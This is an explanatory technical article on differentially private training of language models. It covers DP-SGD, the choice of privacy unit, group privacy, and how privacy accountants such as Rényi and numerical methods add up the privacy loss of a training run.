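# Differentially private training of language models: implementation errors, privacy accounting, and the cost in computation and accuracy

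## What does differentially private training promise, and how does it work?

Differentially private training trains a machine-learning model under a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training data can affect the result. Two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), specify the limit. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006 for statistics on databases, and *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) adapted it to deep neural networks. The paper's algorithm, DP-SGD, caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise. It remains the standard method for language models.

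Differentially private training is worth considering because language models memorise some of their training text. A model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and for some passages it learns the exact continuation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B, an older model whose training corpus is public. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the corpus and had it continue with the tokens it rated most probable. The next 50 tokens matched the original exactly for 0.74% of the passages. For passages from entries dated after the training cutoff, the rate was 0.04%, based on a single match to text the model had in fact been trained on. The comparison with unseen text matters more for shorter continuations, which a capable model can often predict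 without having memorised them. With 10-token continuations the two rates were 7.54% and 1.84%, so ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

The average is less than one percent, but some texts are much easier to extract. From Llama 3.1 70B, another older open model, the same researchers could expect to recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, given 100,000 attempts at each passage. Counting only exact matches also misses harmful leaks, such as a person's address with a comma out of place. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted a Wikipedia passage as extractable if random sampling would produce it at least once in a thousand attempts. Allowing a few altered tokens raised the extractable share for OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

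Differentially private training seems to reduce memorisation. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. In a test on about a million samples of training text, every non-private model in Google's Gemma family showed some memorisation, but VaultGemma showed none. Such a test can't rule out leaks, because it tries only one way of prompting on a sample of the data. Differential privacy limits leakage under any attack, including attacks not yet invented.

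### The definition

A useful training procedure has to leak something about individual texts, and the sensible question is how much. Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, explains why some leakage is unavoidable. Suppose that removing one record never changed the procedure's output. Removing a second record, then a third, and so on until none remained would not change it either, so the procedure would produce the same model from the whole of Wikipedia as from an empty file.

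Take a randomised procedure M, here the entire training run, and two neighbouring datasets D and D′, which differ in one unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An outcome is a complete set of trained parameters. S might be the set of all models that complete a certain sentence with a certain phone number. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so one unit of data can't make any outcome much more or much less likely. The probabilities come from the randomness in the training, and the definition assumes nothing about the data. The guarantee therefore applies to the training procedure, and nobody can determine ε by inspecting a finished model.

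The δ allows for rare outcomes that exceed the e^ε ratio. The survey *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) uses a worst case to explain how small δ should be. A procedure that exposes each of n records with probability δ would expose δn records on average, so δ should be far smaller than 1/n. VaultGemma's δ is about 10⁻¹⁰.

The choice of unit (a sentence, a document, or everything one person wrote) determines whose text the guarantee protects. The guarantee must also specify how neighbouring datasets differ. Some papers add or remove a unit, some blank one out, and some replace one with another. At equal ε, adding or removing a unit gives about the same protection as blanking one out. Replacement is about twice as demanding because it removes one unit and adds another, so an ε of 4 under replacement is roughly comparable to an ε of 2 under addition and removal. Published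 tables often list ε values side by side without correcting for this difference.

The amount of noise needed to hide one unit depends on sensitivity, the most that a computed quantity can change between neighbouring datasets. A count of records has sensitivity 1. A sum of numbers between −1 and 1 has sensitivity 1 under addition and removal, and 2 under replacement, because a −1 may become a +1. A sum of numbers of unlimited size has no finite sensitivity, so no finite amount of noise can hide a single entry's effect. The gradients used to train a neural network generally have no size limit either, so DP-SGD has to clip them.

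### What a given ε lets an observer infer

Suppose an observer knows every record in the dataset except one and wants to know whether that record was included. After seeing the trained model, the observer updates the odds that it was included by Bayes' rule. When δ = 0, differential privacy limits the change in those odds to a factor of e^ε in either direction. In *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) proved a similar limit for an observer with any side information, including when δ > 0.

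A survey technique from 1965 gives a simple example of the ratio. Each respondent tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent tosses again and answers yes or no according to the second toss. A person whose true answer is no will say no 75% of the time, and a person whose true answer is yes will say no 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. An interviewer who was 50% sure of a person's true answer before hearing the response can be at most 75% sure afterward.

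The same arithmetic for other values of ε, with δ set to zero:

| ε | Largest factor on the odds (e^ε) | A 50% suspicion can rise to | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |
| 1000 | about 10^434 | effectively 100% | effectively 100% |

At ε = 1 the observer learns little, but at ε = 8, which is within the range that deep-learning researchers commonly accept, the formula permits near-certainty. Igamberdiev, Vu and colleagues (2024), who present *DP-NMT*, a software framework for private machine translation, label ε values of 1, 5 and 1000 as very, moderately and weakly private. Even "weakly" overstates the formal guarantee at ε = 1000, which gives no meaningful protection, though the noise added at that level may still weaken some attacks.

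These figures are upper bounds, and the real risk can be well below them. A large ε means only that the (ε, δ) guarantee cannot rule out successful attacks. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, start from the standard bound on an attacker's accuracy, (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1), which passes 99% well before ε reaches 10. They argue that much of the alarm comes from this conversion, which discards most of what the analyst knows about the noise. For their main example, the state-level release of the 2020 US census with ε = 10.6, the standard analysis allows an attacker to gain more than 99 percentage points over guessing. Their analysis allows at most 52, which is still a lot. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that one person in 10,000 has, the gain is under 0.001 points. Gomez, Kulynych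 and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, conclude that a single (ε, δ) pair is incomplete and potentially misleading, and propose reporting a Gaussian DP guarantee instead.

### The algorithm

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, the SGD in DP-SGD. The program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on those examples rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

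It would be simpler to train normally and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected that, because nobody has a useful bound on how far the final parameters of a deep network depend on one record, and noise sized for the worst case would destroy the model. They put the protection inside each step instead:

1. Draw a batch. Include each of the N training examples independently with probability L/N, where L is the intended batch size. This is Poisson sampling, and the actual size of the batch varies.
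2. Compute a per-example gradient g for each example in the batch separately. This step accounts for much of the extra time and memory that private training takes.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping norm, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). A short gradient stays as it is. A long one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add noise once to the sum. Each coordinate receives an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
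6. Divide by the fixed number L.
7. Multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

Differentially private training clips each example's gradient before summing them. Plenty of ordinary training code also clips gradients, but usually after averaging them, which gives far weaker protection. One very large gradient can then determine the direction of the average, so a single example can move the clipped average by as much as 2C, where C is the clipping threshold. Clipping before the sum limits that movement to at most C/L, where L is the batch size.

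Differentially private training adds noise once per update, not once per example. The formula in the appendix of Igamberdiev and colleagues' paper puts the noise term inside the sum. Read literally, it adds an independent draw for each example, which multiplies the noise's standard deviation by the square root of the batch size L, so a batch of 10,000 would have 100 times the intended noise. This would make the model worse without weakening privacy. The noise can be added in parts if they combine to the correct total. VaultGemma's training code, for example, computes each update in 64 parts and adds a smaller, calibrated amount of noise to each.

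The divisor is fixed because the true batch size depends on whether the target example is in the batch. Dividing by the true size would let that example change the weight of every other example's gradient, and the sensitivity would no longer be C/L.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two parameters and a batch has three examples, with gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, −2), whose lengths are 5, 0.5 and 2. The clipping norm is 1, the noise multiplier is 1 and L is 3. Clipping shrinks (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), leaves (0.3, 0.4) unchanged and shrinks (0, −2) to (0, −1). The clipped sum is (0.9, 0.2).

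Removing any one example changes this sum by at most 1. For instance, removing (0, −2) changes it to (0.9, 1.2). Without clipping, removing (3, 4) would have changed the sum by 5, and removing a more unusual text might have changed it by 500.

The program then adds noise with standard deviation 1 to each coordinate. The clipped sum has length 0.92, and the noise has an average length of 1.25. In 42% of draws, the second coordinate changes sign. In about 18%, the noisy sum points more than 90 degrees away from the clipped sum, so the step goes backwards. If the draw is (−1.1, 0.7), the noisy sum is (−0.2, 0.9), which keeps almost none of the original signal. The program divides this sum by 3 and updates the parameters with (−0.07, 0.3).

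A larger batch reduces the noise relative to the signal. With 3,000 examples, a thousand for each of the three gradients, the clipped sum is (900, 200) and the noise still has standard deviation 1. After division by 3,000, the signal is (0.3, 0.07), the same as for the batch of three, but the noise has fallen from 0.33 to 0.0003. The useful quantity is the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. Larger batches also weaken privacy, because each example takes part in more of the steps, but the reduction in noise usually outweighs this.

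Real models need large batches even more because training adds noise to every coordinate, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For VaultGemma, with a billion parameters and a noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise in one update is roughly 19,000 times as long as the clipping norm, while the sum of a thousand clipped gradients is at most 1,000 times as long. Comparing lengths somewhat overstates the damage, because noise in unrelated directions partly cancels over many steps, but it makes VaultGemma's expected batch size of 517,989 less surprising.

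Clipping also changes the direction of the summed gradient, and no batch size corrects this. The unclipped gradients sum to (3.3, 2.4), which points 36 degrees above the horizontal axis, while the clipped sum points 13 degrees above it. The gradient (3, 4) is two and a half times as large as (0, −2), but clipping reduces both to the same norm. Raising the clipping norm to 5 would preserve the direction exactly, but it would also raise the standard deviation of the noise to 5.

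The guarantee needs δ because normal noise has no outer limit, so no finite ε covers every outcome. Using the same numbers, suppose the observer knows the other two gradients, sees the noisy sum, and wants to know whether (0, −2) was in the batch. The second coordinate centres on 0.2 if it was and on 1.2 if it was not. A value of 0.2 is 1.6 times as likely with the example as without it. A value of −2.8 is 33 times as likely, and the ratio keeps growing as the value falls. But with the example present, a value of −2.8 or lower occurs only about once in 740 draws, and δ allows for such rare cases.

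### From one step to a finished model

Two properties extend the guarantee from a single noisy sum to a trained model. The first is composition, which means that several private computations on the same data are together still private, with a larger privacy budget. In the simplest version, the ε's and the δ's each add up, so a thousand steps at ε = 0.01 have a total ε of at most 10. For long training runs, simple addition greatly overestimates the privacy loss. A privacy accountant, which is software that tracks the loss more precisely, gives a much smaller total.

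The other property, post-processing, means that the guarantee survives anything done with the output of a private computation, as long as no one goes back to the data. In DP-SGD the private outputs are the noisy gradients, and the parameter update is arithmetic on them. The guarantee therefore covers every intermediate model, the final model and every sentence the model generates. Compressing or attacking the model does not weaken it. But if engineers train ten models and keep the one that scores best on the private text, that choice uses the data again, so the privacy accounting must include it.

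### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits how much the presence of one unit can change what a model learns, but the model can still learn patterns that many units share. If ten thousand forum posts report that the water in a town makes people ill, a differentially private model can learn this, and a reader can then draw conclusions about a resident who never posted.

The same holds for secrets that several people write down. Suppose fifty colleagues mention in their emails that a manager is getting divorced. Deleting one email changes almost nothing, so a model can learn of the divorce without breaking a guarantee that applies to single emails. Igamberdiev and colleagues advise against using such systems on real sensitive data yet, partly because a data point is not the same as a person and several documents can contain the same sensitive fact. Protection for k units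 together weakens from ε to kε. VaultGemma's training mixture could include a single document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units under its guarantee, so the stated ε of 2 becomes 14 for a sequence that appears seven times.

The guarantee also applies only to data used in the private part of training. If a company privately fine-tunes an ordinary pretrained model on customer emails, it protects the emails but leaves the pretraining text as exposed as before. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that differential privacy deals with anonymisation, and that consent and restraint in collecting data are separate matters. No value of ε can therefore show that the people who wrote the text agreed to its use.

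### When the stated ε is true

A published ε depends on an argument that can fail in several places. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, lists common pitfalls as "privacy hazards".

The privacy proof has to hold for the model that the engineers train. Batch normalisation layers are a known problem because they rescale each example using statistics of the whole batch. One text can therefore alter the gradients of other texts, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that text's total effect on the update.

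The privacy proof applies only if the code matches it. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. They attribute most such errors to how components are combined, for example when a program underestimates a sensitivity or scales the noise wrongly, and consider the basic noise-adding routines usually sound.

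The way batches are sampled during training has to match what the privacy accounting assumes. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced the algorithm in 2016, wrote that in practice they shuffled the data and split it into groups for efficiency, while their analysis assumed that each example entered each batch independently.

The accounting has to include every use of the private data, such as tuning the learning rate on it or building the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, if its vocabulary comes from private text. VaultGemma reuses a tokenizer that Google built without differential privacy, so the model's ε does not apply to the text used to build the tokenizer.

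The unit of privacy has to match what the people in the data need protected. A guarantee of ε = 1 per sentence can be true and still offer very little protection to someone who wrote ten thousand of the sentences.

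## Whose text does the guarantee protect?

If a table has one row per patient, a guarantee that covers one row covers one patient. Text has no such natural unit, because one person may write thousands of emails and may also be the subject of other people's emails. Whoever trains the model therefore has to choose the unit that the guarantee covers.

Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2024), in *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text*, give an example from a corpus of German and English customer-support chats, where one person's full name appears in two lines of the same chat. Translation systems usually train on single sentences, so a sentence-level guarantee limits the effect of either line but gives a weaker limit for the two together. Vu and colleagues say this breaks the guarantee, because they take differential privacy to assume independent data points. The definition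 makes no such assumption, and the guarantee still holds for each sentence, though it is not a guarantee for the person named.

The amount of text per person also varies widely. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted training records per sender in a public collection of emails from Enron, the failed energy company. The median sender had 2 records and the most prolific had 5,049. A per-record guarantee therefore gives the median sender almost the stated protection, but gives the most prolific sender practically none.

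| Unit | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | A password or number written once | Anything repeated or implied in another sentence |
| Fixed-length sequence | One stretch of text, wherever the cuts fall | The rest of a long document, and other copies |
| Document | A whole email, article or chat | The same author's other documents |
| User | Everything one person wrote | What other people wrote about that person |

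Sentences and sequences are popular units because training programs already split text that way. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the prompt instead. Larger units protect more but leave fewer training examples. When Vu and colleagues joined the lines of each support chat into one document, 13,380 examples became 355. Each document then enters batches more often than a single sentence did, so training needs more noise to reach the same ε.

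### What happens when several units belong together

A guarantee for one unit implies a weaker one for any group of k units. To see why, remove the units one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, D_k, each a neighbour of the next. The definition applies to the first pair:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ.

Applying it again to D₁ and D₂, and substituting, gives

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

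After k steps the multiplier is e^(kε), so ε becomes kε. The added term is δ times the sum 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). The usual rule bounds this sum by k times its largest term, e^((k−1)ε), so δ becomes k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ.

The growth in δ is what ruins the guarantee. Here is the rule applied to VaultGemma, whose guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰:

| Units in the group (k) | ε | Largest factor on the odds, ignoring δ | δ |
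|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.07 |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | 4.7 |

No probability exceeds 1, so once δ passes 1 the inequality holds for every procedure, including one that publishes the data. A smaller starting ε only delays this. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ per sentence, δ passes 1 at 17 sentences. Vu and colleagues reject this way of deriving a document guarantee from a sentence guarantee because the longest dialogues in the three corpora they used have 40, 99 and 313 utterances.

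### VaultGemma's sequences

The engineers sampled documents into the training mixture and packed them into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and VaultGemma's guarantee protects one such sequence. A document can have at most seven copies, though *VaultGemma* reports fewer than three for most sources. For seven copies, ε becomes 14 and δ rises from about one in nine billion to about one in 8,000.

These figures are a loose upper bound because the rule must hold for every private procedure, so it uses only ε and δ and ignores how DP-SGD works. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, gives a tighter bound by calculating the privacy loss from the distribution of the number of copies in a batch. Under Poisson sampling, this distribution is binomial. When the sampling probability q is small, most batches contain no copies, a few contain one, and very few contain several.

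The difference can be large. In Ganesh's example, training runs for 2,000 steps with q = 1/100, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. A widely used Google tool that relied on the generic rule returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more examples. Under that rule, a δ of 10⁻⁶ for the group requires a far smaller δ for each example, which was small enough to cause numerical errors.

A similar calculation for VaultGemma requires the number of sequences, which is about 12.7 billion if the 13 trillion tokens in its dataset fill them evenly. On that assumption, Ganesh's method gives an ε of roughly 6 for seven identical copies at the original δ, which is well below 14 but still three times the headline figure.

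Packing makes k harder to determine. A short document can share a sequence with several others, so that one unit covers them all. It can also be split across two sequences, so seven draws may touch as many as 14 sequences, for which the generic rule gives no guarantee. A 10,000-token report fills about ten sequences each time it is drawn, or roughly 70 over seven draws. Nobody outside Google could work out k for someone who wrote hundreds of web pages, and Google may not be able to either, because web text seldom comes with a reliable record of its authors.

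### Making the person the unit

When the data records who wrote each example, training can protect each person directly. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) defined neighbouring datasets as differing in all of one user's examples. It rejected the generic group rule because the resulting privacy loss would be too high.

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, compared two ways of training under this definition. One keeps at most G examples from each user, discards the rest, and runs ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to hide a group of G. The other samples users instead of examples:

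1. Include each user in the batch independently, with the same probability.
2. Take up to G examples from each chosen user and average their gradients.
3. Clip each user's average to length C.
4. Continue as in ordinary DP-SGD, but divide the noisy sum by the expected number of users in a batch.

A sender with 5,049 emails can then move the sum by at most C, the same limit as for a sender with two. The clipping is enough for the guarantee, and G only controls how much computation each user requires. The privacy accounting works as it would for examples, with users in their place.

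Both methods need more noise because they have fewer units and so sample each one more often. The Enron training set has 240,173 records but only about 18,000 senders, so a batch of 1,000 is one in 240 of the records but one in 18 of the senders. *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, a theoretical paper, reports that the error added by privacy falls in inverse proportion to the number of users, but only with the square root of the number of samples from each. Doubling the number of users therefore reduces this error as much as quadrupling the text from each one.

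Capping contributions also throws text away. With example sampling, Charles and colleagues got the best results when the cap, G, was close to the median number of examples per user. That meant a cap of about 128 for Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and 16 for CC-News, a collection of news articles. Stack Overflow's 342,477 users wrote almost 400 examples each on average, so a cap of 128 discards at least two thirds of the text, and CC-News loses at least 80%. A higher cap would keep more, but everyone's text would then get the noise needed to hide the heaviest contributors. User sampling wastes less text because it can pick different examples each time it samples the same person.

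On Stack Overflow, user sampling did at least as well as example sampling in every setting Charles and colleagues tried. Its advantage tends to be greatest when each user's texts are varied, because the texts' gradients partly cancel when averaged, which allows a lower clipping norm. The results on CC-News are less clear. The 2024 paper reports that user sampling did especially well at small ε (stronger privacy), but Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, list stronger privacy among the settings where it did not have the advantage. Both report that fine-tuning with either method improved on the pretrained model.

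These results have limitations. The "users" in CC-News are website domains, and the privacy accounting used ten times the number of domains in the dataset. The experiments also shuffled the data, although the accounting was for random sampling, and Charles and colleagues warn against reporting guarantees for sensitive data when the two don't match. The model had 350 million parameters, which was small even in 2024.

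Chua and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on Enron with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With user sampling and ten records per user, perplexity was 18.6 without privacy, 29.9 at ε = 8 and 34.0 at ε = 1. These increases combine the general effect of private training with the extra effect of protecting whole users instead of single examples. After tuning, perplexity at ε = 1 was 33.4 with user sampling and 33.5 with the capped, example-based method. The capped method is easier to add to existing code, so such a small difference may not justify rebuilding a data pipeline.

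Theorists have proposed algorithms that need less noise when different users' gradients nearly agree. Chua and colleagues checked whether one of the best of these would help on real text. For most settings, the algorithm needed users' gradients to differ by no more than about a tenth of the clipping norm, but on the emails and a set of book summaries they differed by about the full clipping norm. People's writing in these datasets is evidently too varied for the method to work.

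### User-level training on phones

Google trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, with the device as the unit of privacy. A device is close to one person, though someone who types on a phone and a tablet counts twice. Google uses federated learning, in which many devices contribute to a shared model under a central coordinator. In the older system, phones computed gradients themselves, and each could contribute only once in a set period, such as six days.

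*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. Phones upload encrypted text once, and servers train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor whose running code can be verified. Because all the uploads are available in advance, each device's contributions can be spaced evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, a device in the old system could have contributed up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between contributions. The new system limited each device to three contributions, at least 1,822 rounds apart. This reduced the noise multiplier needed for the same privacy budget from 9.54 to 5.16.

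In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the best new model roughly matched the existing model on typing speed and corrections, with a privacy budget a third as large when measured in zCDP, a different measure of privacy loss from ε. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one, so ε falls by less than half. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

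Unlike other systems, the new one lets outsiders check the privacy unit. Before uploading data, a phone verifies that a public log lists the programs allowed to read it, and anyone can inspect those programs to see how they limit each device's influence. The check depends on the hardware's trusted execution environments, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current ones have known security limitations.

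### Can any unit match what people mean by privacy?

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that no choice of unit can cover all the text that reveals a person's private information. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, Bob replies with a question about custody of the children, and Bob later messages Charlie about it. Deleting everything Alice wrote leaves the secret in both of Bob's messages. If the unit is the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, deleting it removes Bob's reply but not his message to Charlie. Text can also expose people who wrote none of it. Brown and colleagues found an email in the Enron collection in which an employee gave a colleague his wife's social security number.

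Their deeper objection is that group privacy weakens as more people share a secret, even though widely shared information is not necessarily less sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, leaked records of offshore companies, for over a year before publication, and the material was no less confidential. The ideal unit of protection would be the secret itself, but someone would then have to find every sentence that reveals or hints at each secret. Differential privacy is attractive because it avoids having to decide what is sensitive.

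This is a convincing case against calling a model "privacy-preserving" without further explanation, but a much weaker one against differential privacy. Brown and colleagues accept that the formal guarantee holds however the texts are related, and that training with it is better for an individual than training the same model without it. A user-level guarantee fully covers secrets that stay within one person's writing, such as a search history, and covers small groups reasonably well. If only Alice and Bob wrote about the divorce, a guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for each user gives the pair ε = 2 and δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same generic rule gives no guarantee for a group of 300 journalists.

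Stating the unit also lets people check the guarantee. An engineer can confirm that the code clips once per user, and an analyst can count how many units a person's text occupies and calculate the remaining protection. Nobody knows how to run a comparable check on a promise that a model will respect the context in which people shared information. Brown and colleagues would instead train only on text that its writers meant for the public. Selecting that text remains difficult, as they concede, and requires the same judgements about context and intention for every text in the corpus.

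## How is the privacy loss of a whole training run added up?

DP-SGD produces a noisy gradient at every step, and each gradient leaks a little about the units in its batch. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps, and its ε of 2 covers the total leakage from all of them. A smaller run shows how privacy accountants calculate such a total. Each example enters a batch with probability q = 0.01, the noise multiplier σ is 1, and training stops after T = 1,000 steps, so each example is used about ten times. The target δ is 10⁻⁵.

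Simply adding the ε's and δ's limits each step to a δ of 10⁻⁸. At that δ, one noisy sum has an ε of about 5.8 if the target example is certain to be in the batch, so 1,000 sums have a total ε of about 5,800. That total would allow an observer's odds to change by a factor with about 2,500 digits.

Addition gives a useless total because it assumes the worst outcome at every step. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, considers a program that publishes k noisy counts, where one person's data raises every count by 1. The evidence about that person reaches its maximum only if all k noise draws are positive, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. For 1,000 counts, that is about one in 10³⁰¹. In an ordinary run, some outputs are evidence that the person is in the data and others are evidence that they are not, so much of the evidence cancels out.

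A rule called advanced composition takes account of this. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, state it as follows: if each of k steps is (ε, δ)-private, the whole is (ε′, kδ + δ′)-private, with

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 5,000 steps at ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, simple addition gives a total ε of 50, and this rule gives 3.9. When ε is small, the first term dominates, and it grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

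### How random batches reduce the loss of each step

In the example run, a given text is absent from 99 batches in 100, and an observer doesn't know which ones. This uncertainty protects the text, an effect known as amplification by sampling. If a step is (ε, δ)-private for the examples in its batch, then with Poisson sampling it is private for the whole dataset with

ε_sampled = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ_sampled = qδ.

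For small ε, the ε after sampling is close to qε, so a step with ε = 0.1 falls to about 0.001. Amplification is much weaker when the starting ε is large, because the formula depends on e^ε. In the example run, sampling reduces the relevant ε only from 4.9 to 0.84, which adds up to 840 over a thousand steps. Advanced composition gives an even larger total, above 1,200, because its second term grows quickly once the ε of a step is no longer small.

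Amplification depends on each batch being sampled at random and kept secret. Many programs shuffle the data instead, and the formula above does not cover shuffling.

### What the accountants track

Both composition rules start from a single (ε, δ) pair for each step, which describes only the worst possible outcomes. Privacy accountants get much smaller totals by tracking the privacy loss, the natural logarithm of how many times as likely an output is with the target example as without it. An output that is 33 times as likely with the example has a loss of 3.5. A negative loss means that the output is more likely without the example, so it is misleading evidence if the example was used. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025), a paper on alternative noise distributions, describes the loss as the actual ε of one output. The loss is random because the noise is random, and the losses of successive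 steps add up.

The accountant therefore finds the distribution of the total loss Z, which is the sum of the losses from each step, and computes the guarantee from its upper tail. For any chosen ε, δ is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) for the pair of neighbouring datasets that makes this average largest.

The **moments accountant**, which Abadi and colleagues introduced together with DP-SGD, tracks averages of e^(λZ) for a range of values of λ. These averages multiply from step to step, so their logarithms add. A large average indicates a heavy tail, and a standard inequality converts each average into a limit on δ. The program uses the λ that gives the tightest limit.

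**Rényi accounting.** Rényi differential privacy made the same idea into a general definition. It measures the distance between the two output distributions P and Q by the Rényi divergence of order α, where α is greater than 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

At a fixed order α, the divergences of the steps add exactly, and adding ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) converts the total to ε. In the example run, the best whole-number order is 8. Each step adds 0.00089 at this order, so 1,000 steps total 0.89. The conversion adds 1.64, giving an ε of about 2.5. A tighter conversion gives about 2.1. The result is always a valid upper limit but somewhat too high, because a few averages can't fully describe the tail of a distribution.

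**Gaussian approximation.** The sum of many small independent losses is roughly normal, by the central limit theorem. In one step the loss has a standard deviation of about q√(e^(1/σ²) − 1), which is 0.0131 in the example. Over T steps it grows by √T:

μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) = 0.01 × √(1,000 × 1.718) = 0.4145.

The number μ describes how hard it is to tell two normal distributions apart when both have standard deviation 1 and their centres are μ apart. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the conversion is

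δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

and setting δ to 10⁻⁵ gives ε = 1.62.

**Numerical accounting** computes the distribution of the total privacy loss almost exactly. It calculates the distribution for one step, divides it into narrow bins, and combines T copies of it using the fast Fourier transform. Gopi and colleagues made this practical for long runs. When all steps are alike, their program's running time grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The program returns upper and lower limits on ε that are nearly equal. *VaultGemma* used a numerical accountant from Google's public software library.

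Here are the totals for the example run, with the numerical figure computed for these settings:

| Method | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Adding up the steps, ignoring sampling | about 5,800 |
| Adding up the steps, with sampling | about 840 |
| Rényi accounting, original conversion | 2.5 |
| Rényi accounting, tighter conversion | 2.1 |
| Numerical accounting | 1.83 |
| Gaussian approximation | 1.62 |

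### Why the Gaussian approximation can be too low

Only the last row understates the privacy loss. At ε = 1.62, the true δ is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly five times the stated value.

The error comes from rare steps with very large privacy losses. If we measure the noisy sum along the direction of the target example's gradient, in units of the clipping norm, it centres on 0 without the example and on 1 with it. A value of 5 gives a privacy loss of 0.64, which is 49 times the standard deviation of the loss in an ordinary step. A normal distribution would almost never produce a loss that large, but about one run in 1,700 has a step this extreme, which is far too often to ignore when δ is one in 100,000.

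The approximation improves as steps accumulate, since the ordinary losses come to outweigh the rare ones. Ponomareva and colleagues published Rényi and numerical figures for a dataset of a million examples with batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The formula above supplies the last column:

| Length of training | Rényi | Numerical | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch (200 steps) | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
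| 100 epochs (20,000 steps) | 4.95 | 4.62 | 4.48 |

The Gaussian approximation understates the privacy loss by more than a third after one pass through the data and by 3% after 100 passes. Rényi accounting becomes more accurate too, but it overstates the loss throughout, which is the safer error. Gopi and colleagues also found in their own test that the Gaussian accountant significantly understated ε. Now that numerical accountants are free and fast, there is little reason to use the Gaussian approximation for a published figure. It is still useful for planning, because its one-line formula shows roughly what each setting does. For example, μ doubles when the number of steps quadruples or the sampling rate doubles.

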